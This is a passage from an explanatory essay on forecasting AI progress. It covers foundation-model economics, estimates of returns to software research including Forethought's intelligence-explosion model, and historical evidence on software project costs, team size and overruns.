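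Hanson replied with an argument from economics. He thought both sides agreed that people can see and control the connections between services more easily than what happens inside them, but disagreed about how large an efficient service would be. Economists have studied a similar question about when companies should make something themselves and when they should buy it. It tends to pay a company to make whatever it must coordinate closely with its main decisions and cannot easily specify in a contract. For everything else, smaller suppliers tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up under one giant monopolist, and most scholars now think they were wrong. Hanson suspected the critics were making the same mistake. He granted that machine learning systems have less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but thought it a vast exaggeration to conclude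 that much broader systems would have little visible structure.

The comparison with companies raises the right question, how closely the tasks have to be coordinated, but is less helpful in answering it. Companies stay small partly because managers cannot know everything their staff know and have to pay people to supervise other people, whereas a single network can use what it learned from one task on the next with almost no overhead. Shah's evidence is also incomplete, because it came from networks that each learned one kind of task. In early 2019 nobody had shown that a single network could learn most of those kinds of task.

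### Foundation models and the cost of generality

A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model that could attempt several tasks without separate training for each. In March 2019, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that over 70 years AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their systems, which helped at first but later held back progress. Simpler methods that could use more computing power eventually outperformed these systems in chess, Go, speech recognition and image recognition. He identified search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

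Sutton argued against building in knowledge that people write by hand, as in Cyc. A system with many parts can still learn the content of each part, so his argument counts more heavily against Hanson's defence of Cyc than against Drexler's services. Drexler's forecast suffered because of the economics of foundation models.

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett set out the difference in 2023. He took Drexler's model to suggest that developers would train a new system for each task, starting with the tasks that need the least computing power, so that automation would spread gradually. If each task costs S, then m tasks cost

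m × S

With a foundation model, developers pay a large cost F once and a small cost a to adapt it to each task, so the total is

F + m × a

In Barnett's invented example, separate training costs $1 trillion per task (S), while a shared model costs $999 billion (F) plus $1 billion per task (a). The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion with separate training and about $1.01 trillion with a shared model. With the shared model, each task after the first costs only $1 billion. Barnett described this as one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

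He still expected some specialisation. A large general model costs more to run than a small one, so a company that only wants translation has a reason to compress the model until it does little besides translate. He expected that only a few companies could afford to train the best foundation models, which would make the industry much more concentrated than a market of many independent services.

Drexler revisited his report in the same year. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but acknowledged that a single technology, the language model, provides translation, summaries, conversation and code. He conceded that this weakened one of his arguments against general agents, that they would be too complicated to build, though he did not think it decisive. He thought the rest of his model had held up. Companies adapt general models to particular jobs through further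 training and instructions, so generality had made specialisation easier. He still knew of no persuasive argument for putting everything into one agent.

Hanson's forecast was less accurate about the range of tasks than about timing. He expected improvements to be narrow, whereas a better foundation model is better at thousands of tasks at once. But Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2, and he expected the trend to continue without a sudden jump. He guessed that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything people do would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation. At the low end of that range, the change could be fast by most people's standards without depending on a single insight.

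Yudkowsky was closer to right than Hanson about how far a general learning method could go. His scenario in which a single project gets far ahead of all others has not happened so far. Several companies have models of similar ability that use much the same methods.

### The parts around the model

The AI products that companies sold in 2025 and 2026 combine a foundation model with ordinary software. In a typical coding agent, a program sends the model a request and a list of tools, such as a search engine or a command line. The model outputs text that specifies a tool, the program runs that tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the program also keeps notes in files and returns them to the model when needed.

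Some products use several models or several copies of one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send simple questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons at length. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research tool in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents, which search in parallel and report back.

Drexler predicted that neural networks would use conventional software much as people do, through interfaces at least as good as the ones people have. He also expected developers to combine networks and ordinary code in increasingly varied ways as the technology moved from research into products. A coding agent that types commands into a terminal fits both predictions.

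The internal structure of a system like Anthropic's fits the services model less well. Drexler expected parts with different skills, whereas the subagents in such a system can be copies of similar general models with different instructions. Developers divide the work among them to save time and to limit how much text each copy has to process. The agents also pass requests to each other in ordinary language, which makes them easy to connect but gives up the precise interfaces that Brooks thought a system needed. Integration is still difficult in the large projects that agents build.

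Some of the structure may be temporary. In 2022, users got better answers to mathematical problems by telling a model to work step by step, and developers later trained models to do this without being told. Sutton's lesson suggests that other additions will also become unnecessary. But a bank will still want its customers' balances in a database, because they change every minute and have to be exact. It will also want a separate program to decide who may move money, since a model that can make mistakes should not be the only check on itself. More capable models do not remove the need for parts like these, which are the best remaining support for Hanson and Drexler.

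### The ladder of generality

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality". Each rung is an advance that reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. The ladder starts with machines built for one purpose and rises through programmable computers and machine learning to models that follow written instructions. With machine learning, for instance, people collect examples instead of devising rules for each task.

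If the ladder continued until the effort reached zero, one system would do everything without further development. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has roughly happened in some areas. Language models have made a translation program almost trivial to build, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess in hours from little more than the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor do not see the same trend where mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is a poor substitute for the real world. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, since better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But developers could not safely let cars that drove badly learn on public roads, so each round of improvement had to be small, and the process took more than two decades.

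Brooks's rule is weak, but it helps show why the difference matters. If a program takes one unit of effort to write for private use and nine as a finished part of a larger system, then a model that writes the private version without human effort cuts the total from nine units to eight, or by 11%. Agents can also write tests and documentation, which would reduce some of the other eight. They can do less to reduce the work of trying a system on real patients or real roads and waiting to see what goes wrong.

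## Measured returns to research on software

Arguments about generality and integration don't settle how much faster software improves when more people, or more AI agents, work on it. Researchers have measured this for a few kinds of program, and some well-known forecasts of rapid AI progress now depend on their figures. The measurements are also relevant to an older dispute about whether software improves the way hardware does.

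### Lanier's objection and Kurzweil's reply

By 2000, the computing power that a given sum could buy had been doubling about every 18 months for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. Some technologists extended the trend to predict that computers would surpass people by about 2020. Jaron Lanier (2000), a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, thought they were forgetting the software. In *One Half a Manifesto*, he accepted that a machine a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, but argued that people had shown no sign of being able to write a program that would make it intelligent.

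Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 this took about an hour. By 2000 he had a much faster laptop with a much larger disk, but he had to leave the program running overnight. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data from disks, and for many tasks, twice as much data takes more than twice as long to process. Lanier also considered software brittle, because a small mismatch between two parts can stop a whole program. Larger programs contain more old code written for other purposes, and so more mismatches. Like Lehman, he partly blamed deadlines. He expected that if hardware kept improving for another 20 or 30 years and software did not, looking after computers would occupy almost everyone alive.

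Lanier also considered whether software might improve itself by learning. He imagined a neural network running on the Linux operating system and growing until it could rewrite Linux. He doubted this would happen, because in every example he knew, the parts of a system that change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

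In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied that software had improved dramatically in virtually every area. In 1985, a $5,000 speech recognition program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. It was inaccurate, and users had to pause between words. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, recognized continuous speech and needed only a few minutes of training.

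Kurzweil had picked a favourable case, which Lanier had already conceded. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) had questioned whether such trends predict anything or merely connect milestones chosen to fit. The same doubt applies to Lanier's own laptop example. Both examples also mix software with hardware, since the $50 program ran on a computer from 2001 and the slow index covered a much larger disk.

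Events have contradicted Lanier's thought experiment about Linux. Most large AI models run on Linux, and over two decades neural networks have changed enormously without requiring a rewrite of the operating system, which has changed far less.

### Progress in older algorithms

Researchers separate software gains from hardware gains by fixing the task and the standard of performance, then working out how much computation each generation of programs needs. If a new program gets the same result with half the computation, software efficiency has doubled.

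Katja Grace collected records of this kind in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She looked at logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. In many areas, she found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs, for instance, had gained about 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for roughly half of that. Progress was fairly smooth from year to year, as Hanson would have expected.

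The rates varied widely. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation, had roughly doubled in speed every year, while entrants in competitions to solve logic problems had improved by only 5% to 15% a year. Grace warned that some of the fastest series had attracted attention because they were fast, so they probably overstate progress in general.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson did a broader survey in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They used textbooks and research papers to study 113 families of algorithms, where a family is a set of methods for solving the same problem. They compared formulas for how many steps each method needs in the worst case as the problem gets larger, and did not run any programs.

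The speedup from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the problem. A simple method takes about n² steps to sort a list of n items, and a better one takes about n × log₂(n). The better method needs about a hundredth as many steps for a thousand items and about one fifty-thousandth as many for a million, so the speedup is about 500 times larger for the longer list.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, summarises the results for very large problems. Close to half of the families had hardly improved in several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and about a quarter had doubled in less than a year. A forecaster who used these families as a reference class for AI would need to know in advance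 whether AI belonged with those that hardly improved.

Both studies contradict Lanier on algorithms, but they provide little evidence about his complaint concerning large programs. A sorting method is a small component with an exact specification, and neither study measured how long it takes to add a feature to an operating system full of old code.

### Efficiency gains in AI

In AI, researchers usually measure how much computation it takes to train a model to a given standard. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that training an image recognition model to the 2012 standard took 44 times less computation by 2019. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, later fitted a statistical model to results from networks of many sizes and found faster progress. Anson Ho and colleagues did something similar for language models. The table gives these results and two others that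 Forethought collected.

| Task | What researchers measured | Period | Time to double | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | Computation for training | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Image recognition (Erdil and Besiroglu) | Computation for training | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Language models (Ho and colleagues) | Computation for training | 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
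| The game of Go (Hernandez and Brown) | Computation for training | A short period | 4 months | 8 times |
| Language models (an informal analysis) | Price of running a model | From November 2021 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of this spread arises because the studies measure different things. The price of running a model also falls when chips get cheaper or when companies accept smaller profits. The Go figure covers a short period, as does a figure of 25 days for the video game Dota 2. Statistical uncertainty is large even within one study. Ho and his colleagues' 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so the gain for language models could be from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year.

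Most of these series also cover only the initial training, though developers now get much of their improvement from later steps, such as giving a model tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single technique of this kind often improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, at least in particular fields. New abilities are even harder to measure. ChatGPT was far more useful in conversation than the model it came from, but no measure of computation reflects that improvement.

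Forecasters therefore have to choose a doubling time for AI software. Forethought chose about 6 months in a March 2025 paper, then assumed 3 months in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025). The shorter doubling time raises the yearly gain from fourfold to sixteenfold.

### What r measures

A growth rate alone doesn't show how hard people worked for it. If efficiency doubled while the number of researchers grew tenfold, each researcher was achieving less. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out to measure what research effort returns, using an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

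(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is software efficiency and the left side is its rate of growth. I is the research input at that moment, and θ is a constant. The number β shows how much harder further improvement becomes as the software gets better. The number λ shows how much a larger research effort speeds up progress at any one time, and it is below 1 if people working side by side duplicate or obstruct each other's work. The returns to research are

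r = λ / β

If λ is 1, the equation implies that A^β eventually grows in proportion to cumulative research. Doubling cumulative research then multiplies A by 2^(1/β), or 2^r, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. This interpretation of r also holds for other values of λ if research input grows at a steady percentage rate.

Under steady growth, r is also the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. This makes r easy to estimate, but in practice the estimate can be badly wrong.

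### The estimates from chess and other software

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of computers that plays many games between the old version and the new one. The developers also publish how much Stockfish's rating rises when it gets more time to think, so Erdil and colleagues could convert rating gains into efficiency gains, with about 99 Elo points corresponding to a doubling of efficiency. They had 255 measurements of the program's strength from 2013 to 2024 and used the number of tests completed each day as the measure of research input.

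They fitted a version of Jones's equation that allows for random variation and sudden jumps. The jumps mattered because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The best fit had λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1.

The easy method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. This method assumes that efficiency is growing at a steady rate that the growth in research can sustain. But if r is 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. On the fitted model, Stockfish was improving much faster than it could have for long.

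Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other fields. For each field, they started from a very broad range of possible values for r and used that rate to narrow it. They measured research input by counting the different people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
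| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic problem solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Only the range for logic problem solvers is entirely above 1, and it is the least reliable. Erdil and his colleagues derived its doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law with a statement in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They also had only one data point per field, so they could not check whether the equation fits.

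Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for the American economy, using 66 data points on productivity and the number of researchers. The result was about 0.25, well below the values for software. But productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that the 66 points provided only about as much information on λ and β as three independent ones would have. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Estimating r for AI is difficult for the same reason, because research staff, computing power and efficiency have all risen steeply at once.

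Epoch AI gave most weight to chess in its summary of this work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, because the chess data are the best. It considered an r above 1 very plausible for software in general but did not think the evidence was strong.

The same measure allows a fairer comparison between software and hardware than Lanier and Kurzweil could make. Davidson has estimated that r was about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, though both estimates may be somewhat too high. Lanier was therefore probably right that returns to research have been higher in hardware than in software. But the returns in software have still been good, and better than in the economy as a whole.

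### Why the value 1 matters

Suppose AI systems take over all research on AI software while the number of computers stays the same. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But further improvements are harder to find, because the easier ones have already been made. The value of r determines which effect is larger.

Each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers are available to do it. If nothing else holds them back, the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

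2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.8, each takes 19% more. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

Small differences in r build up. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take about 6 months at r = 1.2 and about 25 months at r = 0.8. At r = 1.2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 9 months, which is impossible because even perfect software needs some computation. Any forecast with r above 1 therefore has to include a point at which returns fall.

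Progress can still be rapid for a while when r is below 1. In its March 2025 paper, Forethought considered r = 0.7, again with a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times more efficient in under a year. Forethought suggested this might roughly match the annual improvement in leading AI systems at the time, including gains from better and more numerous chips.

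### From r to a forecast

Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for accelerating progress that comes from software alone. To judge whether one could happen, Eth and Davidson took the estimates for vision and the other fields and added one for algorithms in general. Sherry and Thompson's median algorithm family had improved by 28% a year on very large problems, while American employment in programming and degrees in computer science had grown by around 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. The same easy method overstated r for Stockfish, and most programmers don't do research on algorithms. Eth and Davidson asked readers to be especially skeptical of the result.

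They then raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, because the older series leave out new abilities and improvements after initial training. They later cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because the computing power available for experiments had always grown each year but would not grow in this scenario. They concluded that an explosion was at least fairly likely if nobody intervened.

In the August paper, Forethought made each adjustment separately:

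| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger machines arrive on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

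Forethought's final range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with equal percentage steps treated as equally likely. It reports a chance of about 60% that progress would speed up after AI takes over the research. That figure follows almost entirely from the choice of range, because 58% of the range, measured in percentage steps, lies above 1. It also depends on Forethought's judgement that r should be doubled to adjust for capability. Small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Without the doubling, the median would be 0.6, and a range of the same proportional width would give about a 27% chance of acceleration.

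Forethought also softened the formula. The time for each doubling changes by a factor of

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p is below 1 because many researchers working at once get in each other's way and because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Forethought's median for p is 0.3. At r = 1.2, each doubling then takes 97% as long as the last, where the simpler formula gives 89%. Progress still speeds up whenever r is above 1, but much more gradually.

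The model needs two more inputs. One is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Forethought imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It put the initial speed-up at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8, based on surveys of AI researchers, a simple economic model and other people's estimates. The other input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought compared AI training with human learning, guessed how far human learning falls short of ideal, and estimated a gain of between a millionfold and ten-thousand-trillionfold. It called this a massive remaining uncertainty.

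Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. It estimated a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would happen in one year. These are years of progress at the recent pace, and Forethought attributes half of that progress to software and half to computing power. With no extra computing power, three years of total progress therefore requires six years of software progress.

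The estimates of r have little effect on Forethought's one-year forecasts, which depend mostly on how much it expects the first AI researchers to speed up progress. If the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up, fitting six years of software progress into one year would require a speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60% chance in Forethought's range. Ten years of progress would require a speed-up of 20, which has a 17% chance. The full model gives 57% and 18%. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. The model gives a 41% chance of three years' progress within four months, compared with only about 21% from the initial speed-up alone.

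### From chess and image recognition to AI research

Chess games have clear results, so a computer can test within hours whether a change to Stockfish helps. Some AI research is similarly easy to test, such as reducing the computation needed to train a model. But developers also want models that give sound advice or carry out long projects, and checking whether they have succeeded may take months of use. A value of r estimated from chess could therefore be too high for that work. It could also be too low, because AI researchers can look for improvements in data, training methods and tools, while developers of a mature chess program have fewer options left.

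A more serious problem is that the Stockfish estimate uses the number of tests as its input, and a test is mostly computation. The estimate therefore measures the return on more computing power, along with whatever extra human effort came with it. In Forethought's scenario, the number of AI researchers grows rapidly while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. The input in the Stockfish estimate is much closer to that fixed computing power than to the growing number of researchers.

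Estimates from other fields rely on rough counts of people. The number of authors who publish on computer vision includes students who write one paper and leaves out engineers who publish nothing. It also excludes outsiders whose ideas proved useful, as Meta's list of contributors does. If the effort that mattered grew half as fast as the number of authors, the easy estimate of r would double. Researchers also move into fields that look promising, so fast progress may attract people as well as result from their work. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this with Stockfish but didn't find one.

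The vision estimate covers the computation needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a given set of computers can run depends on the computation needed to run a finished one. The two often improve together, and Forethought expects developers to turn more efficient training into more capable models, but accounting for this required the contested adjustment that doubled r.

Some gains also depend on scale, as those from a better sorting method do. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate, based on work by Ho and colleagues, that the efficiency of training language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and found that these together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From published results, they estimated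 that other innovations had added less than another tenfold, so the total gain at small scale was less than a hundredfold.

Most of the missing gain came from the switch to transformers. Gundlach and his colleagues compared transformers with an older type of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. When they extended that trend to the largest models of 2023, the total gain came to about 6,900-fold. Developers would have benefited much less from transformers without the growth in computing power.

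Forethought allowed for this by multiplying r by 9/16, the ratio between Erdil and Besiroglu's doubling time for image recognition and the slower one that Hernandez and Brown found at a fixed standard of performance. Gundlach's results suggest a larger reduction. A hundredfold gain is fewer than 7 doublings, and a 22,000-fold gain is more than 14, so progress at small scale produced at most 46% of the doublings in the headline figure. With 46% in place of 9/16, Forethought's median for r would fall from 1.2 to just under 1. This correction is rough because it comes from small models, whereas an automated laboratory would have a fixed but very large stock of computing power. Nobody has measured how many improvements remain at that scale.

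## Records of human software teams and projects

Estimates of r relate progress on a kind of software to all the research that goes into it, so they don't show what happens inside a single project as it grows, takes on staff or falls behind schedule. Companies have kept records of their projects since the 1960s. Researchers can now also study the edit histories of open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and change.

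### Boehm's cost model

In 1981 the American engineer Barry Boehm published the Constructive Cost Model, or Cocomo. Its simplest version estimates effort from the size of the program alone:

effort = a × size^b

Effort is in person-months and size is in thousands of lines of code. Boehm fitted the model to records of 63 completed projects and published constants for three kinds of project.

| Kind of project | a | b | Effort for a program ten times as large |
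|---|---|---|---|
| Small team, familiar kind of program | 2.4 | 1.05 | 11.2 times |
| Intermediate | 3.0 | 1.12 | 13.2 times |
| Tight constraints from hardware and regulations, such as air traffic control | 3.6 | 1.20 | 15.8 times |

With the constants in the last row, a program of 10,000 lines takes 57 person-months and one of 100,000 lines takes 904. The larger program needs 15.8 times the effort, so each person-month produces 37% less code. Liang's forecast for people who direct coding agents amounts to b = 1, where doubling a project's size doubles the work. At b = 1.20, doubling the size multiplies the work by 2.3.

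*Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* (Boehm and Valerdi, 2008) explains why Cocomo raises project size to a power. Local costs, such as the cost of one more instruction, add to the total, while system-wide ones, such as the cost of a security requirement, multiply it. A factor belongs in the exponent if it matters more in large projects than in small ones, as do rework after poor early design decisions and poor cooperation within the team.

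Boehm revised the model in the 1990s because the original assumed that teams finish each stage before starting the next, which fewer of them were doing. In the new version, Cocomo II, b varies with the project from 0.91 to about 1.23, so a well-run project can need less effort per line as it grows. Boehm and Valerdi report that its estimates came within 30% of the actual effort for 75% of 161 projects. But Boehm's team had used those same projects to fit the model, so the figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. The team had also blended the statistics with expert opinion, which improved the fit but means that the constants partly reflect what experienced managers believed.

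Other archives give less support for an exponent above 1. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) describes a study by Lavazza and colleagues of an international collection of company projects. After discarding more than half the records, mostly for poor quality, Lavazza's team usually found no statistically clear effect of size on productivity. Productivity increased with size for projects in Java and decreased for those in the older language PL/I.

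Staffing may also distort the records. Boehm and Valerdi mention organisations that were more productive on complex software than on simple software because they gave the complex projects to their best people. If managers also give large projects to their best people, the records understate how much productivity falls as projects grow.

In the 1980s Boehm hoped that software cost estimation resembled astronomy in the time of Tycho Brahe, whose observations later allowed Kepler and Newton to find laws. By 2008 he and Valerdi had concluded that the comparison fails because software projects, unlike planets, change how they behave. Each new way of building software, such as assembling it from reusable components, made the existing cost models less accurate until someone refitted them. Coding agents are probably a larger change than any of those. A forecaster can reasonably assume that some costs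 will still grow faster than the size of the program, but has little reason to apply an exponent of 1.20 to agents. The exponent is even less relevant to the number of weights in a model, which developers can increase tenfold without writing more code.

### Team size in open-source projects

Unlike COCOMO's basic formula, which concerns program size, Brooks's law concerns the number of people on a project. Researchers who looked for Brooks's law in open-source records reached opposite conclusions from what seemed to be the same kind of data.

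Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, found that larger groups produced more per person. They divided each project's history into five-day windows, then compared the number of active developers in each window with the group's output. Output grew as

output ∝ (active developers)^β

with β averaging about 4/3. Doubling the group multiplied output by about 2.5.

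Ingo Scholtes and two colleagues challenged this result with data from 58 other projects, nearly all different from Sornette's. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) gives the exponents from both studies. In Scholtes's data, the amount of code changed per team member was roughly proportional to team size to the power −0.86, so doubling a team raised its total output by only about 10%.

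The two groups had made different choices at almost every step:

| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, of which 134 had fewer than 50 contributors | 58, all with more than 50 contributors |
| Measure of output | Number of file edits | Number of characters changed |
| Members of the team | Everyone active in the same 5 days | Everyone active in the past 295 days |
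| Period for each calculation | 250 days | The project's whole history |

The definition of a team has a large effect on the results. Under Scholtes's definition, a volunteer who fixes one bug and leaves remains a member for most of a year, which lowers the average output per member. When his group divided the output only among people active that week, the exponent changed from −0.86 to −0.36. Sornette's definition has the opposite weakness, because it counts only people who produced something within a five-day window. In the week before a release, more people contribute and each may also do more. This method would attribute the extra work to the team's larger size, even if the approaching release had caused both.

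Maillart and Sornette attributed much of the conflict to the choice of projects, since the gains in their own data faded once more than 30 to 50 developers were active. Gut and Goldman tested this by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. Output per person fell with team size in 130 of 159 Sornette projects under Scholtes's method, and rose with team size in 55 of the 58 Scholtes projects under Sornette's method. The results therefore depended more on the choice of method than on the choice of projects.

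Gut and Goldman also traced part of the conflict to two details of the calculations. Sornette's group had kept only the periods with a statistically strong relationship between team size and output, which tended to discard periods when size made little difference. Scholtes's group had included each project's first days online, when one or two people may upload code that they or others wrote earlier, which makes small teams look extremely productive. After correcting for both, Gut and Goldman still found rising output per person in about 85% of all the projects by one method and about 37% by the other.

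In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) sampled projects more carefully. The group included Scholtes and both of his earlier co-authors, so they were not neutral. Most open-source projects are tiny, so a random sample contains few large teams. The researchers therefore sorted projects into ten bands by team size and drew about equally from most of them, ending with 201 projects and more than 100,000 developers. They measured output in several ways, from characters changed to code complexity, and got similar results.

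They estimated that doubling a team cuts average output per person by 22% to 30%, so total output rises by 40% to 56%. These figures compare teams whose members work with the same number of colleagues and edit other people's code equally often. Editing other people's code was associated with much lower output. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation between observations, so the result is a poor guide to any particular team.

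This is the best of the open-source evidence, and it supports Brooks's view that extra people bring diminishing returns. It doesn't test his law that adding people to a late project makes it later. Volunteers on an open-source project seldom have a fixed deadline, and a team whose total output rises by 40% has not slowed down. To test the law, researchers would need records of comparable late projects, some of which added people and some of which did not.

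### Cost overruns and their heavy tail

Records of company and government projects contain deadlines and budgets. Boehm and Valerdi cite surveys by the Standish Group, a consultancy, in which 35% of projects in 2006 finished on time and within budget, 46% overran, and 19% were cancelled.

The size of overruns varies widely. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, studied 1,471 information technology projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. For one project in six, the cost overrun averaged 200% and the schedule overrun almost 70%. *Overspend?* (2013) reports that the typical project in its public-sector data met its budget but took 24% longer than expected.

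*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is a larger study, covering 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. It compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its managers had estimated, but projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average. The largest overrun relative to budget was on a small project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

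Projects with extreme overruns account for most of the average overrun. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that 18% of IT projects exceed their budgets by more than 50%, and that these projects run over by 447% on average. They would therefore add about 80 percentage points to the average overrun for all IT projects, which is as large as the whole average in the 2022 data. If the two sets of figures cover much the same projects, the other 82% finished on budget on average.

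Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimates, about 11% of the total. On that curve, the share of projects that cost more than x times the estimate is about

0.11 × (x/2)^(−1.3)

for any x above 2. Doubling x reduces the share by only about 60%. On a bell curve, by contrast, a result six standard deviations above the mean is more than a million times rarer than one three standard deviations above it. Cyc's labour came to 13 times its 1985 estimate, which a manager who assumed a bell curve might have considered impossible. The power law puts the chance of a cost overrun of that size at about 1%, and the actual data contain more overruns above tenfold than the curve predicts.

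With a tail this heavy, a single extreme project can noticeably change the average even in a sample of thousands, which may partly explain why the average overrun was 27% in the 2011 study and 80% in the 2022 one. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, which compares IT with 22 other kinds of project, estimates a tail so heavy that the true average is infinite. If so, the average of past projects would tend to keep rising as people collected more records, and no multiplier based on it would be stable.

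Multiplying the estimated cost of every new AI project by 1.8 would give a figure that is too high for most projects and far too low for the few that go badly wrong. A forecast would be more useful if it gave the median and the chances of exceeding two, five or ten times the estimate. Chances calculated from the 2022 data are probably too low, because the data leave out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 companies approached agreed to take part. Companies that track their costs and are willing to share them may manage projects better than the rest.

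Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability are further from this reference class. Project budgets are usually negotiated inside an organisation, and people who want approval have a reason to keep them low that an outside forecaster doesn't have. Several companies are also pursuing the same abilities, and the date of the first success depends on the fastest of them. If each of five companies independently had an 18% chance of a disastrous overrun, the chance that all five would have one is about 1 in 5,000. The real chance is higher because the companies use similar methods, so their difficulties are not independent. But a heavy tail of delays for single projects still implies a much thinner tail for the field as a whole.

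### The march of nines

A project that seems nearly complete can need years more work, and the overrun records don't show why. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system from 2017 to 2022, offered an explanation he called the "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Karpathy claimed that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before.

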